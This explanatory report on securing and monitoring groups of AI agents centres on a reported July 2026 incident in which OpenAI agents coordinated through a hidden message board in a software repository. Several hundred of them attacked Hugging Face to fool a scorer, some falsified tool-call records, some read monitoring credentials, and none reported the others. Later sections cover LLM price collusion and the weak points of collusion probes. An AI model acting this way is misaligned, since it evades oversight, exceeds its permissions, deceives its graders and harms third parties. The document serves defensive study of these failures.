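Security engineers have begun to apply zero trust to groups of agents. Microsoft teaches the approach with a fictional company whose agents review customers' private code. Each agent has its own identity, gets only the access it needs, and must prove its identity when it calls another agent.

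TechInformed reports that guidance from national cyber-security agencies also recommends giving each agent its own cryptographic keys or certificates and listing every agent in a trusted registry, so that the system can refuse any agent that isn't on it. In the hospital, an intruder on the reception computer could not then pose as the coordinator and order the booking worker to cancel appointments. With separate identities, investigators can also see which agent did what, and the hospital can shut out one agent without stopping the rest.

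In Ge's design, an agent holds a token that permits only its current subtask and soon expires. The booking worker might receive a token that is valid for five minutes and lets it make one reservation for Maria Lopez at the diabetes clinic. If the laboratory's note leads it to try to email her record or cancel someone else's appointment, the system blocks it, however persuasive the note was. The design also authenticates the structured data that agents exchange and checks its format. However, the main experiments measure how well a separate judge model catches harmful tool calls, so they don't show how much the tokens reduce spread.

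Limiting which agents can contact each other reduces *k*. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, recommends such limits in *AGENTSEC06-BP03 Establish trust boundaries between agents*. In a flat network, one compromised agent can reach all the others directly. AWS suggests sorting agents into public, internal and privileged zones, with each agent accepting instructions only from authorised coordinators. It adds that a network rule alone is not enough, because it doesn't establish which agent is calling. The hospital could stop the records worker from messaging the booking worker, so a bad instruction would have to go through the coordinator.

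Suppose the note contains a claim that the clinic has to free the 9:20 slot on Thursday. The records worker includes this in its report, and the coordinator, taking it for hospital policy, tells the booking worker to cancel the existing appointment. The message does come from the coordinator, which is allowed to write to the booking worker, and it has the right format. If the booking worker's job includes cancelling appointments, its token allows the cancellation and every check passes. Microsoft acknowledges this limit and treats defences against prompt injection as a separate subject.

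Computer security has long called a program in the booking worker's position a "confused deputy", meaning one that uses its own permission to do something for someone who has none. Reid and colleagues consider agents especially prone to this, because developers generally don't train models to question the authority of whoever instructs them. They recommend that each delegation pass on less authority than the last, and that the system check every privileged action, when an agent attempts it, against what the human authorised.

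That second check would work in this case, because the clerk asked for one new appointment and said nothing about cancelling another patient's. It would be less reliable if the clerk had typed "sort out Thursday's clinic", which could cover almost any cancellation. In a network, the system can judge a nurse's request for access without reading the records, but a message between agents is often both the request and the content. Somebody therefore has to read the message to know what is being requested, even after authentication has established who sent it.

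Even checking every action against the clerk's request doesn't catch a false fact. If the records worker confuses two patients called Maria Lopez, every identity and token is still valid. To find the mistake, a monitor would have to compare the worker's message with the patient database.

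## Channels that nobody designed

Inspecting every message between agents requires a list of the channels that carry them. An unofficial channel won't be on that list, because it is one that agents use to exchange information though nobody intended it for that. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working alone coordinated through such a channel, and about 700 of them joined an attack on another company.

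### Any shared storage will do

Suppose the hospital stops the records worker from sending messages to the booking worker. Both can still open the clinic's calendar, one to look up past visits and the other to make appointments. If the records worker types Maria Lopez's diagnosis into the comment field of an empty slot, the booking worker can read it there. Neither agent has sent a message, so a monitor that reads only messages would miss the diagnosis.

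Agents can use anything as a channel if one can change it and another can notice the change. This includes comment fields, but also the names of files and folders. Even read-only access doesn't guarantee isolation. If a shared calendar shows everyone a list of recent searches, for example, an agent can leave a note by typing it into the search box.

A boundary monitor might catch the comment, because it crosses the boundary as a tool input. But the monitor would normally check whether the reservation is allowed, so a permitted reservation with an odd comment may well pass. If the agents use their shared memory instead, nothing crosses the boundary.

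The hospital could look for these channels by listing everything that two of its agents can both reach, and asking what one agent could change that the other would notice. The list is short for three agents, but much longer for a company that runs thousands of them on shared caches, disks and software stores, and any software update can add to it. When agents only need to read something, giving each its own disposable copy is often safer, because a note left by one agent then never reaches another. That wouldn't work for the calendar, which is useful only because everyone shares it.

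### From a missing file to a message board

Two reports on the July incident came out on 26 August 2026. OpenAI wrote one. The other, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), is by two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment, but OpenAI set the scope and could remove confidential details. Nearly all the records they read dated from 7 July or later.

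OpenAI trains and tests agents in sandboxes that are supposed to keep them apart and, for many tasks, off the internet. The agents still needed software, so the company let them download it from Artifactory, a repository of ready-made software packages that OpenAI ran on its own network. The agents shared a login, and Artifactory doesn't hide one user's activity from others.

On 12 May an agent in a training run needed a data file that it couldn't reach. It left a note in the repository: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents began to find such notes and add their own. They didn't need to break in, because the shared login already allowed them to write files.

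OpenAI attributes the unauthorised communication to training. It teaches its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and it believes they carried this habit over to runs where the tool was switched off. Typically, one agent would save a note for its own later use, and another would find it and infer that other agents were present. Training then reinforced the behaviour. In one training run that contributed to the model behind most of the July activity, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but the rate of more serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

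An outage in early July led OpenAI to rebuild the repository, which erased the notes. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and by the next afternoon agents had started a new board, this time writing their messages as folder names. The test was ExploitGym, in which each agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and some of those may be impossible. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

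The main board began late on 8 July, when an agent asked for help with a task it had concluded was impossible. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. METR counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. They set up mailboxes, assigned one another work and agreed on words for pausing or vetoing a plan. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign their messages cryptographically.

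About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private collections of source code.

The two reports stress different motives. OpenAI's technical report describes agents looking for solutions to their tasks. METR found that the agents already knew how to produce the answers but believed an automated scorer would check their methods, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The accounts overlap more than they conflict. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, a classifier labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records, though the investigators had no time to check those labels carefully.

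Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but most of them carried on anyway. One gave the reason "task impossible, peers doing it". Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. The board may not be the only reason so many joined, since the agents ran on the same few models and had similar problems, but their behavior resembles the copying that Vaid measured in controlled experiments.

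A board also means that inspection has to stop a larger share of bad messages to keep a fault from spreading. When each agent wrote to four others, stopping a little over half was enough to make a fault die out. If 50 agents read a post on a board and half of them act on it, inspection has to stop more than 96%. A group can look sparsely connected on the operator's diagram even though one shared folder connects everyone.

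### What oversight saw, and when

Staff and security tools noticed parts of this several times before the attack. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What people or tools noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Nothing that the report describes |
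| 27 June | A security tool flagged agents probing the research network, and responders traced this to a test and its message board | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The repository failed under the agents' traffic, and responders found signs of administrator-level access | Took the repository offline, rebuilt it and restarted tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | No alert during the main attack on Hugging Face | Nothing |
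| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced an intrusion | Asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity linked to the repository's accounts | Began stopping the runs |
| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | Told Hugging Face and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages |

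Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* singles out the sighting in May and the decision on 27 June, which OpenAI doesn't explain. Since the test required agents to attack software, responders may have thought the probing was an untidy version of the assigned work.

What the responders learned in June also didn't reach the leaders who handled the July outage. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that these leaders didn't know about the board or understand its importance. They blocked the flaw that had given agents administrator access and removed the shared login, which was a sensible response to a break-in. But the board had never depended on the flaw, and the next board worked without a login. The rebuild erased the messages only as a side effect.

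Monitoring had little to do with why the attack faded. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. METR could not establish why, but suspects that some outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. OpenAI's monitoring had not alerted even the researchers running the test (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

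The alert that led OpenAI to contain the agents came six days later and concerned a separate intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. It went off at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI doesn't report that they used these to interfere with the tool. Anderson's requirement that a monitor be tamper-proof is meant to prevent such interference, and the slow response gave the agents more time to reach the tool.

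None of the agents told a human about the others' conduct either. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered doing so. One noted that it had no user to notify, and some took their concerns to the message board instead. Giving agents an address to report to would be easy, though it might not have helped much here, since most agents with doubts about the attack took part anyway.

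### What each kind of monitor could have seen

Agents got past the boundary by using the repository, a service inside it. Many of the agents had no direct internet access, but the repository did, because it had to fetch software from outside. Agents found ways to make it fetch other things for them. A network limit that checked only the agents' own connections would have missed these requests, since they came from an approved service. In Anderson's terms, the repository had become part of the security machinery, and it was neither small nor fully tested. OpenAI concludes that blocking direct access is not enough if agents can reach other systems that have access.

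The agents were working on separate tasks without the collaboration tool, so there were no official messages to inspect during the attack. Even the best judge model available, connected to every channel an organisation had provided for its agents, would have had nothing to read.

A monitor that counted entries without reading them might have done better. The part of the repository that held the main board contained about 20 million entries. About 1.2 million were messages or pieces of files, and METR judged from a first look that fewer than 5% of the rest came from ordinary use. A software store mainly serves downloads, so agents that create thousands of folders there are behaving strangely, whatever the folders are called. But counting would not have caught the first note in May. And although the traffic was heavy enough by early July to cause an outage, nobody dealt with the board as a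 result.

Once somebody knew about the main board, its messages were easy to find because almost all of them began with the same two letters. They were harder to read because agents had split nearly 6,000 files into more than a million pieces, an average of about 180 per file. The investigators could decode roughly three quarters of the files and looked closely at far fewer.

Agents also used channels other than the main board. One had started about five hours before it in a different part of the same repository, where agents requested pages with made-up names and the repository stored the names. Agents also left notes in the descriptive fields of stored items, and shared files through an outside service and datasets on Hugging Face. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication that passed through the repository, and METR thinks little relevant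 communication took place elsewhere. The investigators could only estimate how complete their list of channels was, even though the attack was over and they had the company's help.

A monitor attached to each agent doesn't need the list. Whatever path a note takes, one agent has to do something to send it and another has to read it, and both events appear in the agents' own records. In the hospital, a monitor with access to the records worker's tool calls would see the worker type a diagnosis into an empty slot. If the monitor also read the worker's reasoning, it might identify whom the comment was for.

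### Would reading the reasoning have worked?

OpenAI already monitored its models' chain of thought on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI says the system it was running by late August would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face.

This is plausible because the agents tried to deceive the scorer about their actions but wrote out those plans in their reasoning. One described the repository's cache as "a covert mailbox among agents", and another noted that its user had authorised an attack only on the assigned target. A competent reader could have raised an alarm without subtle inference.

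The timing is also consistent with the claim. Agents started the new board at about 16:00 UTC on 8 July and first extracted internal data from Hugging Face's servers about 60 hours later. A page sent a full day after the board appeared would still have matched OpenAI's description.

But the test was retrospective. OpenAI had used what it learned from the investigation to improve its monitors' recall on these kinds of behaviour, so they should do better on this incident than on the next one. OpenAI gives no recall or false-alarm rate, and METR did not check the claim, which was outside the agreed scope. OpenAI also doesn't say whether reasoning monitors were running on the May training runs where the first notes appeared. If they were, either the monitors missed the early signs or nobody acted on those signs.

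Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face*, is more sceptical. He cites Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist and one of the investigators, who found that AI analysis of the logs often missed important details, was wrong or was hard to understand. In an example from METR's report, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code under a harmless-sounding description. GPT-5.6 Sol, which summarised this for the investigators, didn't make clear that the change was malicious. It also often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

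The investigators had given it a much harder job than a monitor has, though. It had to reconstruct several days of collaboration from more than a thousand very long transcripts, which used about $400,000 of computing credits. An alarm only needs to detect that one agent is discussing stolen credentials. Greenblatt's experience is therefore weak evidence that the alarm would have failed to go off, and better evidence that the people who received it would have struggled to understand what was happening, especially if they relied on AI summaries.

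Kahn would put more trust in strict permissions and live network monitoring, the controls that companies use against employees who might go rogue. Security tools of this kind were useful here because they produced the alerts of 27 June and 19 July, but the alerts achieved little on their own. Tighter permissions would have helped more, particularly if they had stopped agents from writing to a store they needed only for downloads.

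Checking actions might have worked without reading the agents' reasoning. OpenAI ran its auto-review system, in which a second model examines risky tool calls before they take effect, on a sample of records from the incident. In these preliminary tests, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. Auto-review can also block a call, which a system that only pages people can't do. The incident is a good argument for monitoring each agent, but it doesn't show that the monitor must read chains of thought.

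### Two accounts of the agents' records

Any monitor that reads an agent's record depends on that record being accurate, and the two reports seem to disagree about whether it is. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined, in which the agent had altered the record of a tool call. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate these records affected the logs that its graders and monitors read.

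One possible explanation is that OpenAI's graders and monitors read a different record from the transcripts OpenAI gave METR. But METR guesses that a model that graded the agents would have read the same kind of transcript the investigators had.

The statements may instead describe different things. The altered results were already false when the system recorded them. METR looked for agents that had changed entries after they were recorded, and found none that succeeded. A log can therefore be intact, with no entries changed, and still contain a false result. This reading fits both reports better, but neither confirms it. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and checking it was not part of METR's assignment.

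The practical damage appears to have been small. Every altered result that METR found was an obvious, small-scale test, and the steps leading to it were visible earlier in the same transcript. The agents also did not alter their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full record could have read that too. But METR expects its search missed some cases, and a more careful alteration would have been harder to find.

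A changed log and a false entry can both mislead a monitor, so the difference between them hardly matters for monitoring. A second record, collected somewhere the agents can't reach, would let the monitor compare the result in the transcript with what the machine actually did. AgentSight collects this kind of evidence from the operating system. But in July, some agents gained control of the virtual machines they were running on, so a second record would have had to come from outside those machines.

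Some records were missing, partly because resets of the agents' environments had erased them. METR estimates that its transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. An investigator can allow for a gap of that size, but a live monitor with the same gap might miss a crucial exchange.

### Who can stop a run

OpenAI has since changed what happens after an alert. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system in which small detectors read a model's activations at every token. They pass suspicious activity to AI investigators that are slower and use more computing power, which examine the agent's reasoning, its tool actions and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI estimates that the system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors.

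The system covers all training by reinforcement learning and all tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after the system detects something worrying. If the activity looks like a serious security violation, the safety, security and research teams receive a page. If they can't establish within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

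A serious alert should now stop a run unless somebody can show that the alert is mistaken. On 27 June, the run continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. An hour would also have been fast enough in July, when, according to OpenAI, agents took almost 13 hours to get from running code on one Hugging Face server to broad control over several groups of machines.

The new rule might not have changed the decision on 27 June, though. The alert was real, and the responders correctly identified the test and the message board, but they judged that the run could continue. OpenAI doesn't say whether they had the authority to stop it, but it now plans to specify who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. It is also writing severity levels that will cover unauthorised coordination between agents. If a message board ranks below the most serious level, responders could recognise the next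 one and still let the run continue.

Some of the changes don't depend on anyone's judgement. OpenAI removed Artifactory from the environment where these agents ran, which closed that channel whether or not a monitor could have read it. It is also building tools to halt a particular kind of test across the company, and to end a run automatically if the people paged about it don't respond.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes extending monitoring to customers' use of Astra, a more capable model. Classifiers check the model's reasoning and actions and automatically stop work that looks unauthorised. People using ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex may be able to review the action and continue, but for customers who connect their own software to the model, the task just stops. OpenAI expects some stops to be mistaken, including in long-running tasks unrelated to security.

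## Collusion with and without messages

In July, OpenAI's agents used a message board to plan an attack on Hugging Face, and anyone who could read the board would have found the plan. Agents can also agree where no monitor reads, or produce a harmful result together without agreeing on anything. Each kind of collusion leaves evidence in a different place, which affects whether reading messages or watching the boundary works better.

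### Agreements in plain words

Suppose the hospital requires its agents to confirm each patient's identity twice, once when they read the record and once when they book. The booking worker suggests to the records worker that they skip the second check and both report it as done, and the records worker agrees. The calendar receives an ordinary appointment, and the coordinator receives two matching reports. Message inspection is more likely to catch this, because the agents wrote down their plan. A boundary monitor would have to notice the absence of the database query that the second check should have produced.

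Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, cite an experiment by the company Andon Labs in which language models that could communicate used that ability to collude. Simple tools may be enough to catch such cases. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, examined conversations recorded by other researchers in which agents colluded openly without being told to. A classifier based only on which words appeared had an AUROC of 0.89, while a detector that used the models' activations scored 0.50, no better than chance.

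### Agreements out of sight

Message inspection misses agreements that agents make over an unwatched channel, and agents can also hide coordination in a transcript that a monitor reads in full. Besides the July attack, *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (Molinari and Bettineschi, 2026) cites a case from September 2026 in which 100 agents at Google DeepMind coordinated over an unmonitored channel to cheat on their evaluation.

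Boundary monitoring has the better chance here, provided the result is recognisably wrong, as a theft usually is. Bad advice may be harder to recognise. Suppose four agents advise the hospital on which of two scanners to buy, and two of them have secretly agreed to push the worse one. Their recommendation looks like honest advice when it crosses the boundary, so the monitor would have to work out for itself which scanner the evidence favours.

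### High prices without an agreement

Suppose the hospital buys surgical gloves from two suppliers, and each supplier has an agent that sets its prices. The agents never write to each other, but each can see what the other charges. If each expects the other to match a price cut, neither has much reason to cut first. The hospital then pays more than it would if the suppliers competed, and there is no message to inspect. Economists call this tacit collusion. Both suppliers may be happy with the result, so the overseer who would reject it is a competition authority rather than either agent's owner.

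Fish and colleagues tested whether language models behave this way. In each run, two firms sold similar products for 300 rounds. Both agents set a price at the same time, and a formula then worked out each firm's sales from the two prices. Lee and Park (2026), who use the same market in *Faithful yet Collusive*, put the competitive price at about 1.47 for a product that costs 1 to make. At that price, neither firm could earn more in a single round by changing its own price. The two firms together would earn most at about 1.92. The formula gives these approximate profits per round:

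| Prices | Firm A's profit | Firm B's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.92 | 34 | 34 |
| A cuts to 1.66, B stays at 1.92 | 41 | 20 |
| Both charge 1.47 | 22 | 22 |

Firm A gains 7 from one round of undercutting. If the cut leads both firms to lower their prices to 1.47, Firm A then loses about 12 in every later round.

The agents ran on GPT-4. They saw both firms' prices and their own sales and profits for the last 100 rounds, and could leave notes for themselves. Their instructions were to seek the highest long-run profit and included nothing about cooperation or retaliation. Nobody told them the sales formula or that their rival was a machine.

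Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each. One repeated that profit mattered most, and the other pointed out that a price below the competitor's usually sells more. Prices ended above the competitive level with both, but they were much higher with the wording about profit, and the firms' combined profits came close to the maximum. A merchant could therefore raise customers' prices by choosing one harmless-sounding sentence over another. Asking GPT-4 beforehand wouldn't have revealed this risk, because its answer was that it would not help sellers collude.

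Fish and colleagues repeated their GPT-4 experiment with the newer GPT-5.2 in February 2026 and again found prices above the competitive level. The result also held when demand varied at random, when one firm had a better product and when the firms used different pricing agents.

Fear of a price war explains part of the high prices. The researchers reset runs to an earlier round, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let the agent choose again. Its price rose by about 5% of the margin the two firms would earn at their most profitable price. A sentence about undercutting lowered the price by about as much. Actual retaliation was mild. With the wording about profit, an agent followed a rival's 10-cent cut with an average cut of about one cent in the next round. The agents may therefore have feared a harsher response than they would have met.

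A monitor that read the agents' notes would have found little to report. Only 239 of 88,419 sentences mentioned a price war, and businesses ordinarily try to avoid price wars.

### Newer models and a third seller

Lee and Park ran nine models through the same market with two firms and eight of them through a version with three. Every firm in a market used the same model. They scored each run as

(average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (highest joint profit − competitive profit).

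A score of 0 means ordinary competition and 1 means perfect collusion. A score below 0 means the firms earned less than they would have at the competitive price.

| Model | Two firms | Three firms |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | −0.30 | −0.55 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.20 | −1.57 |

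The three commercial models at the top colluded most, and adding a third seller reduced collusion but did not eliminate it. The figures for three sellers are rough because each is based on six runs. Under one version of the instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores averaged 0.41, with a standard deviation of 0.69.

Lee and Park also checked whether the factors a model cited in its chain of thought were the ones that statistically drove its prices. GPT-5's explanations were the most accurate, yet it still kept prices high. Lee and Park conclude that reading the reasoning can't serve as a safeguard on its own. However, the Claude models wrote about cooperating when they priced cooperatively, and the researchers accept that a regulator could have identified the coordination from that text. They did not test a monitor that reads the reasoning for signs of collusion. Their results show that a model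 can explain its prices accurately and still collude. This is a narrower claim than the one in their subtitle, that monitoring the reasoning "cannot detect collusion".

### Evidence in the prices

Boundary monitoring has a better chance than message reading of catching tacit collusion, because the harm is in the prices, which cross the boundary. Here the boundary surrounds all the sellers. A monitor at one glove supplier would see an agent following its instructions and making a good profit. Only someone comparing both suppliers' prices over time could notice that neither ever undercuts the other.

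High prices can also come from high costs, and in a real market nobody knows the competitive price exactly. Comparing markets can help. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites a study of German petrol stations that found profit margins rose after both firms in a local market adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. A rise in costs wouldn't normally follow that pattern. The researchers could see this without access to either program.

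Lee and Park suggest looking for prices that stay above the competitive level and testing how an agent responds to hypothetical price cuts. They warn that the price data may not show which agent is responsible, and that an agent may behave differently once it recognises a test.

### Looking inside the models

The scanner committee remains a problem for both kinds of monitoring, because the agreement is hidden and the advice looks normal. The models' activations may still contain some evidence of the collusion. A probe learns from labelled examples how activations differ between colluding and honest agents, and then scores new agents by that difference.

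*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) introduces NARCBench, a benchmark for testing such probes. Its core has 50 scenarios in which four agents discuss a decision and vote. In half the runs, some of the agents have instructions to steer the vote secretly, and they coordinate in a private channel beforehand. The researchers trained probes on these discussions and tested them on two kinds of unfamiliar task. One is a card game in which the public conversation conceals the coordination. The other is a set of jobs, such as reviewing code or framing news, in which agents have different roles.

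On the card game, the best method for each of four models had an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. Claude Sonnet, reading the transcripts after seeing a few examples, caught 11 of 20 colluding runs. However, the researchers picked the best methods by comparing the results of several ways of combining the agents' scores. An operator has to choose one way in advance, and none was best in every case.

Rose, Cullen and colleagues found that their probes carried over only partly to cases where agents had colluded without instructions. In one set of these cases, agents put the coordination into words in only 2 of 229 episodes, so detectors that don't depend on the text would be especially useful there.

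*Beyond the Transcript* (Kaur, Chari and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that pass internal numbers directly to one another instead of text, which can save time and computing power. In a simulated auction, some bidders had instructions to hold bids down. A monitor learned what harmless exchanges look like and flagged an exchange if it was unusual and lowered the recipient's bid. It measured the effect by comparing the bid with one from a matching case in which the exchange was blocked or harmless.

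The average AUROC was 0.993 when both agents ran on the same model and 0.854 when they ran on different ones. These averages include cases in which the bidders colluded in ordinary text. In the hidden cases, the researchers supplied the signal and told the recipient to look for it. In further tests with up to 100 bidders, the comparison of bids alone separated the hidden cases perfectly, while the check for unusual exchanges scored at most 0.667. The monitor therefore depended heavily on having a matching decision to compare, and an operator would have to produce one for every exchange it wanted to check.

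Molinari and Bettineschi wanted a method that needs no labelled examples, because none exist for tactics that nobody anticipated. Their method, J-PACT, translates activations into words that the model is close to producing. It then looks for two agents that share concepts with each other more strongly than with the rest of the group. The table compares J-PACT's average AUROC over four models with that of NARCBench's probes.

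| NARCBench test | Trained probes | J-PACT |
|---|---|---|
| Committee discussions | 0.993 | 0.921 |
| Card game | 0.999 | 0.991 |
| Jobs with different roles | 0.729 | 0.519 |

J-PACT did little better than guessing on the jobs where agents had different roles. It assumes that honest agents are interchangeable, so anything that two of them share and the others don't is treated as a sign of collusion. But two code reviewers share concepts that the developer doesn't, whether or not they collude. J-PACT also had only one observation of each agent in those jobs, whereas on the committees its score had risen from 0.781 after one round to 0.921 after three. The hospital's coordinator, records worker and booking worker all have different roles, so J-PACT would suit them badly.

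Molinari and Bettineschi also found that 86 of 100 colluders had words connected with misrepresentation, concealment or remorse in their activations before they replied. With honest instructions, 33 of the same 100 agents did. Because the instructions differed, the words could reflect what an agent had read as well as what it had decided.

### Collusion or the instruction to collude?

Mohsin and Rahman show that this ambiguity affects much of the field. In NARCBench's committees, every colluder had an instruction to collude and no honest agent did, so a probe could score well just by recognising the instruction. They reused the 50 committee scenarios to generate 2,500 discussions among three to eight agents, and added 1,476 simulated code reviews.

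Many of these groups only resembled colluders. Some agents had private instructions and a private channel, but an honest reason to coordinate. Others received the same instruction as the colluders, plus a note saying that they had decided to refuse, and they did refuse. Another set received the instruction and could choose whether to follow it. A monitor that detects collusion should flag neither the honest coordinators nor the refusers.

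Detection scores depended heavily on whether the test came before or after the vote. NARCBench scores its committees after the vote, when the result is already in the data. A simple rule that used no AI model and flagged any discussion in which someone voted for the colluders' option had an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote, but it detected nothing before the vote. For two language models that read the public discussion, AUROC fell from 0.97 after the vote to 0.67 before it. Mohsin and Rahman therefore scored every collusion attempt before the vote, including those that failed.

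A probe trained by NARCBench's method could not tell refusers from colluders, with an AUROC of 0.46. A reconstruction of another published detector, AcMAS, flagged 88% of colluders, 85% of refusers and 76% of honest coordinators, but only 19% of agents without special instructions. The larger problem is that both detectors were mostly picking up private instructions rather than collusion.

A probe trained with refusers among the harmless examples separated them from colluders perfectly, but the text that the model had read still included the refusers' note. When Mohsin and Rahman removed the instruction and the private messages and scored the same replies again, the AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61. It fell less in the code reviews and with two other models, to between 0.75 and 0.80. Removing text also gives the probe unfamiliar input, which may explain some of the drop. Even so, the probe flagged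 59% of the discussions in which colluders had the instruction and never acted on it.

Comparisons with text monitors can be misleading too. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued for the chosen option in public before the vote, so a monitor that read only the public discussion had almost nothing to find. The best one the researchers could build caught 5% of attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1%, while the improved probe caught 86%, mainly because the two had access to different information. But colluders who stayed silent usually didn't follow through. In about four fifths of the attempts in which every colluder voted as planned, at least one had argued for the option openly. A monitor could read those arguments, although arguing for an option doesn't prove that anyone colluded.

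### What the probes can still detect

Some of the signal does reflect the agent's own decision. Mohsin and Rahman trained another probe only on agents that had received the same instruction and chosen freely whether to follow it, so the probe could not succeed by recognising the instruction. It separated colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 0.73 even after the researchers removed the instruction.

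Its best version caught 45% of collusion attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1%. If one group task in a thousand involved collusion, only about one alarm in 23 would be justified. Honest agents that coordinate in private caused the worst false alarms, which is a problem for groups with legitimate reasons to do so. More training examples did not help.

A probe that recognises instructions can still be useful if the operator can't see those instructions. The hospital knows what it told its own agents, but it may not know that one of them has read a hostile note or picked up a bad goal in training. Mohsin and Rahman tested the second case by training a collusive goal into some agents, whose instructions didn't mention it. The improved probe distinguished these agents from honestly trained ones almost perfectly (AUROC 0.995).

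Turning that score into an alarm was harder. At the threshold set on the earlier discussions, the probe flagged every group with the hidden goal, but also 21% of the groups with honest training. The probe trained on free choices raised no false alarms but caught only 14% of the groups with the hidden goal. An operator would have to set a new threshold using its own harmless traffic. The test covered only ten scenarios, and the probe may have reacted to traces of the training text instead of a goal.

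Agents that know about the monitor are harder to catch. When the researchers warned all the agents that something was reading their internal state, the share of attempts caught fell from 87% to 71%. It fell to 55% when they also told the colluders to evade detection. Much of the loss came from a general drop in scores, which a new threshold could partly correct. The researchers did not train agents to beat the probe, which would be a more demanding test.

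### Agents that belong to different companies

A probe needs the activations of every agent it is used to check. Someone who runs an open model on their own machines can record them, and OpenAI can record them for its own models. A customer who rents a closed model over the internet normally receives only text. If the hospital built its group of agents on such a model, only the company running the model could use probes.

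Suppose an insurer's agent joins the hospital's group and colludes with the booking worker. The hospital could at best probe the booking worker, which might catch that half of the scheme, but it couldn't compare the two agents as J-PACT does. The insurer probably uses a different model, whose activations have a different structure, so a probe trained on the hospital's model wouldn't work on it even if the insurer gave permission. In the auction, pairing different models caused the drop from 0.993 to 0.854, even though the researchers had full access to both.

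Partial access also weakens the response to an alarm. Kaur and colleagues replaced suspect exchanges with harmless ones for some of the colluding bidders, and could only add written instructions for the others. Bidding moved 35% of the way back to normal when they had full access to a quarter of the colluders, and 93% when they had full access to three quarters. The 93% figure overstates the method's effect, because the researchers measured recovery against the same harmless exchanges they had substituted.

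Access is even less likely for the two glove suppliers because they are competitors. Fish and colleagues quote a law firm's warning that publishing information about pricing algorithms could look like communication with a rival. If both suppliers rent the same company's model, that company could in principle read both agents' activations. Otherwise, a competition authority would probably have to start by examining the prices.

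## Limiting what a message can carry

An overseer can also restrict what the agents can tell one another. If the records worker can only pick a department from a list, it can't paste in Maria Lopez's record, so no monitor has to catch that. The restriction is only useful if the agents can still do their jobs with such narrow messages and have no other way to communicate.

### Lampson's confinement problem

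In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data. The program needs the data to do its work, so the customer can't refuse it access. The customer wants to stop the program from passing the data to the program's owner, which Lampson called the confinement problem. He noted that wrong results leave the customer with evidence, but a leak usually doesn't.

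Lampson listed three kinds of channel through which a program could leak data. It could use storage, for instance by writing a file that the program's owner reads later, much as OpenAI's agents used the software repository in July. It could misuse a legitimate channel, for instance by encoding data in the amount of a bill that the owner has to receive. Finally, it could use a covert channel, Lampson's term for something that was never meant to carry information, such as how heavily the program loads the machine.

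Lampson thought it impractical to stop leaks by cutting the program off from everything else. He proposed letting the customer determine what goes into the legitimate and covert channels. The customer would calculate the bill from published prices, and the owner could accept or refuse the job. Where this control is too burdensome, the customer can tolerate a small leak and limit how much each channel carries. Lampson estimated that a suitably restricted bill could leak only "a few bits or tens of bits".

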